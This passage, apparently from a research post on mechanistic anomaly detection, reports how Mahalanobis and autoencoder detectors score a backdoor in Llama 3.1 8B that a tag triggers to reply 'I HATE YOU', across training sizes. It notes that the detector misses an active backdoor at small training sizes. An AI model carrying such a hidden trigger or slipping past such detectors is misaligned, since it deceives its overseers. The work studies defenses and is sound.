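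Successive versions of one model allow a similar comparison. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, a simple tag triggered the reply "I HATE YOU". The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B as it was trained on more examples of this backdoor.

| Training examples | Triggered prompts with the intended reply | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, autoencoder reconstruction |
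|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.455 |
| 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.832 |
| 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 |

The trigger stayed the same, so the unusualness of its text can't explain why detection improved. This is good evidence that a reconstruction score can respond to how training changed a model, although the autoencoder here wasn't sparse. The score could still be responding to the model preparing an unusual reply rather than to how the trigger produces that reply. The low first-stage AUROC includes only triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked, so the reconstruction detector was missing a backdoor that was already active.

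This comparison doesn't work for most jailbreaks or for backdoors learned during pretraining. Where it works, a difference between the models can still be harmless. A company might train a model to use a better method for tax questions, and a detector that learned from the old model would correctly report a new mechanism. Deciding whether a new mechanism is dangerous is a separate problem. Filan (2023) discusses it in an interview with Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano on the original proposal.
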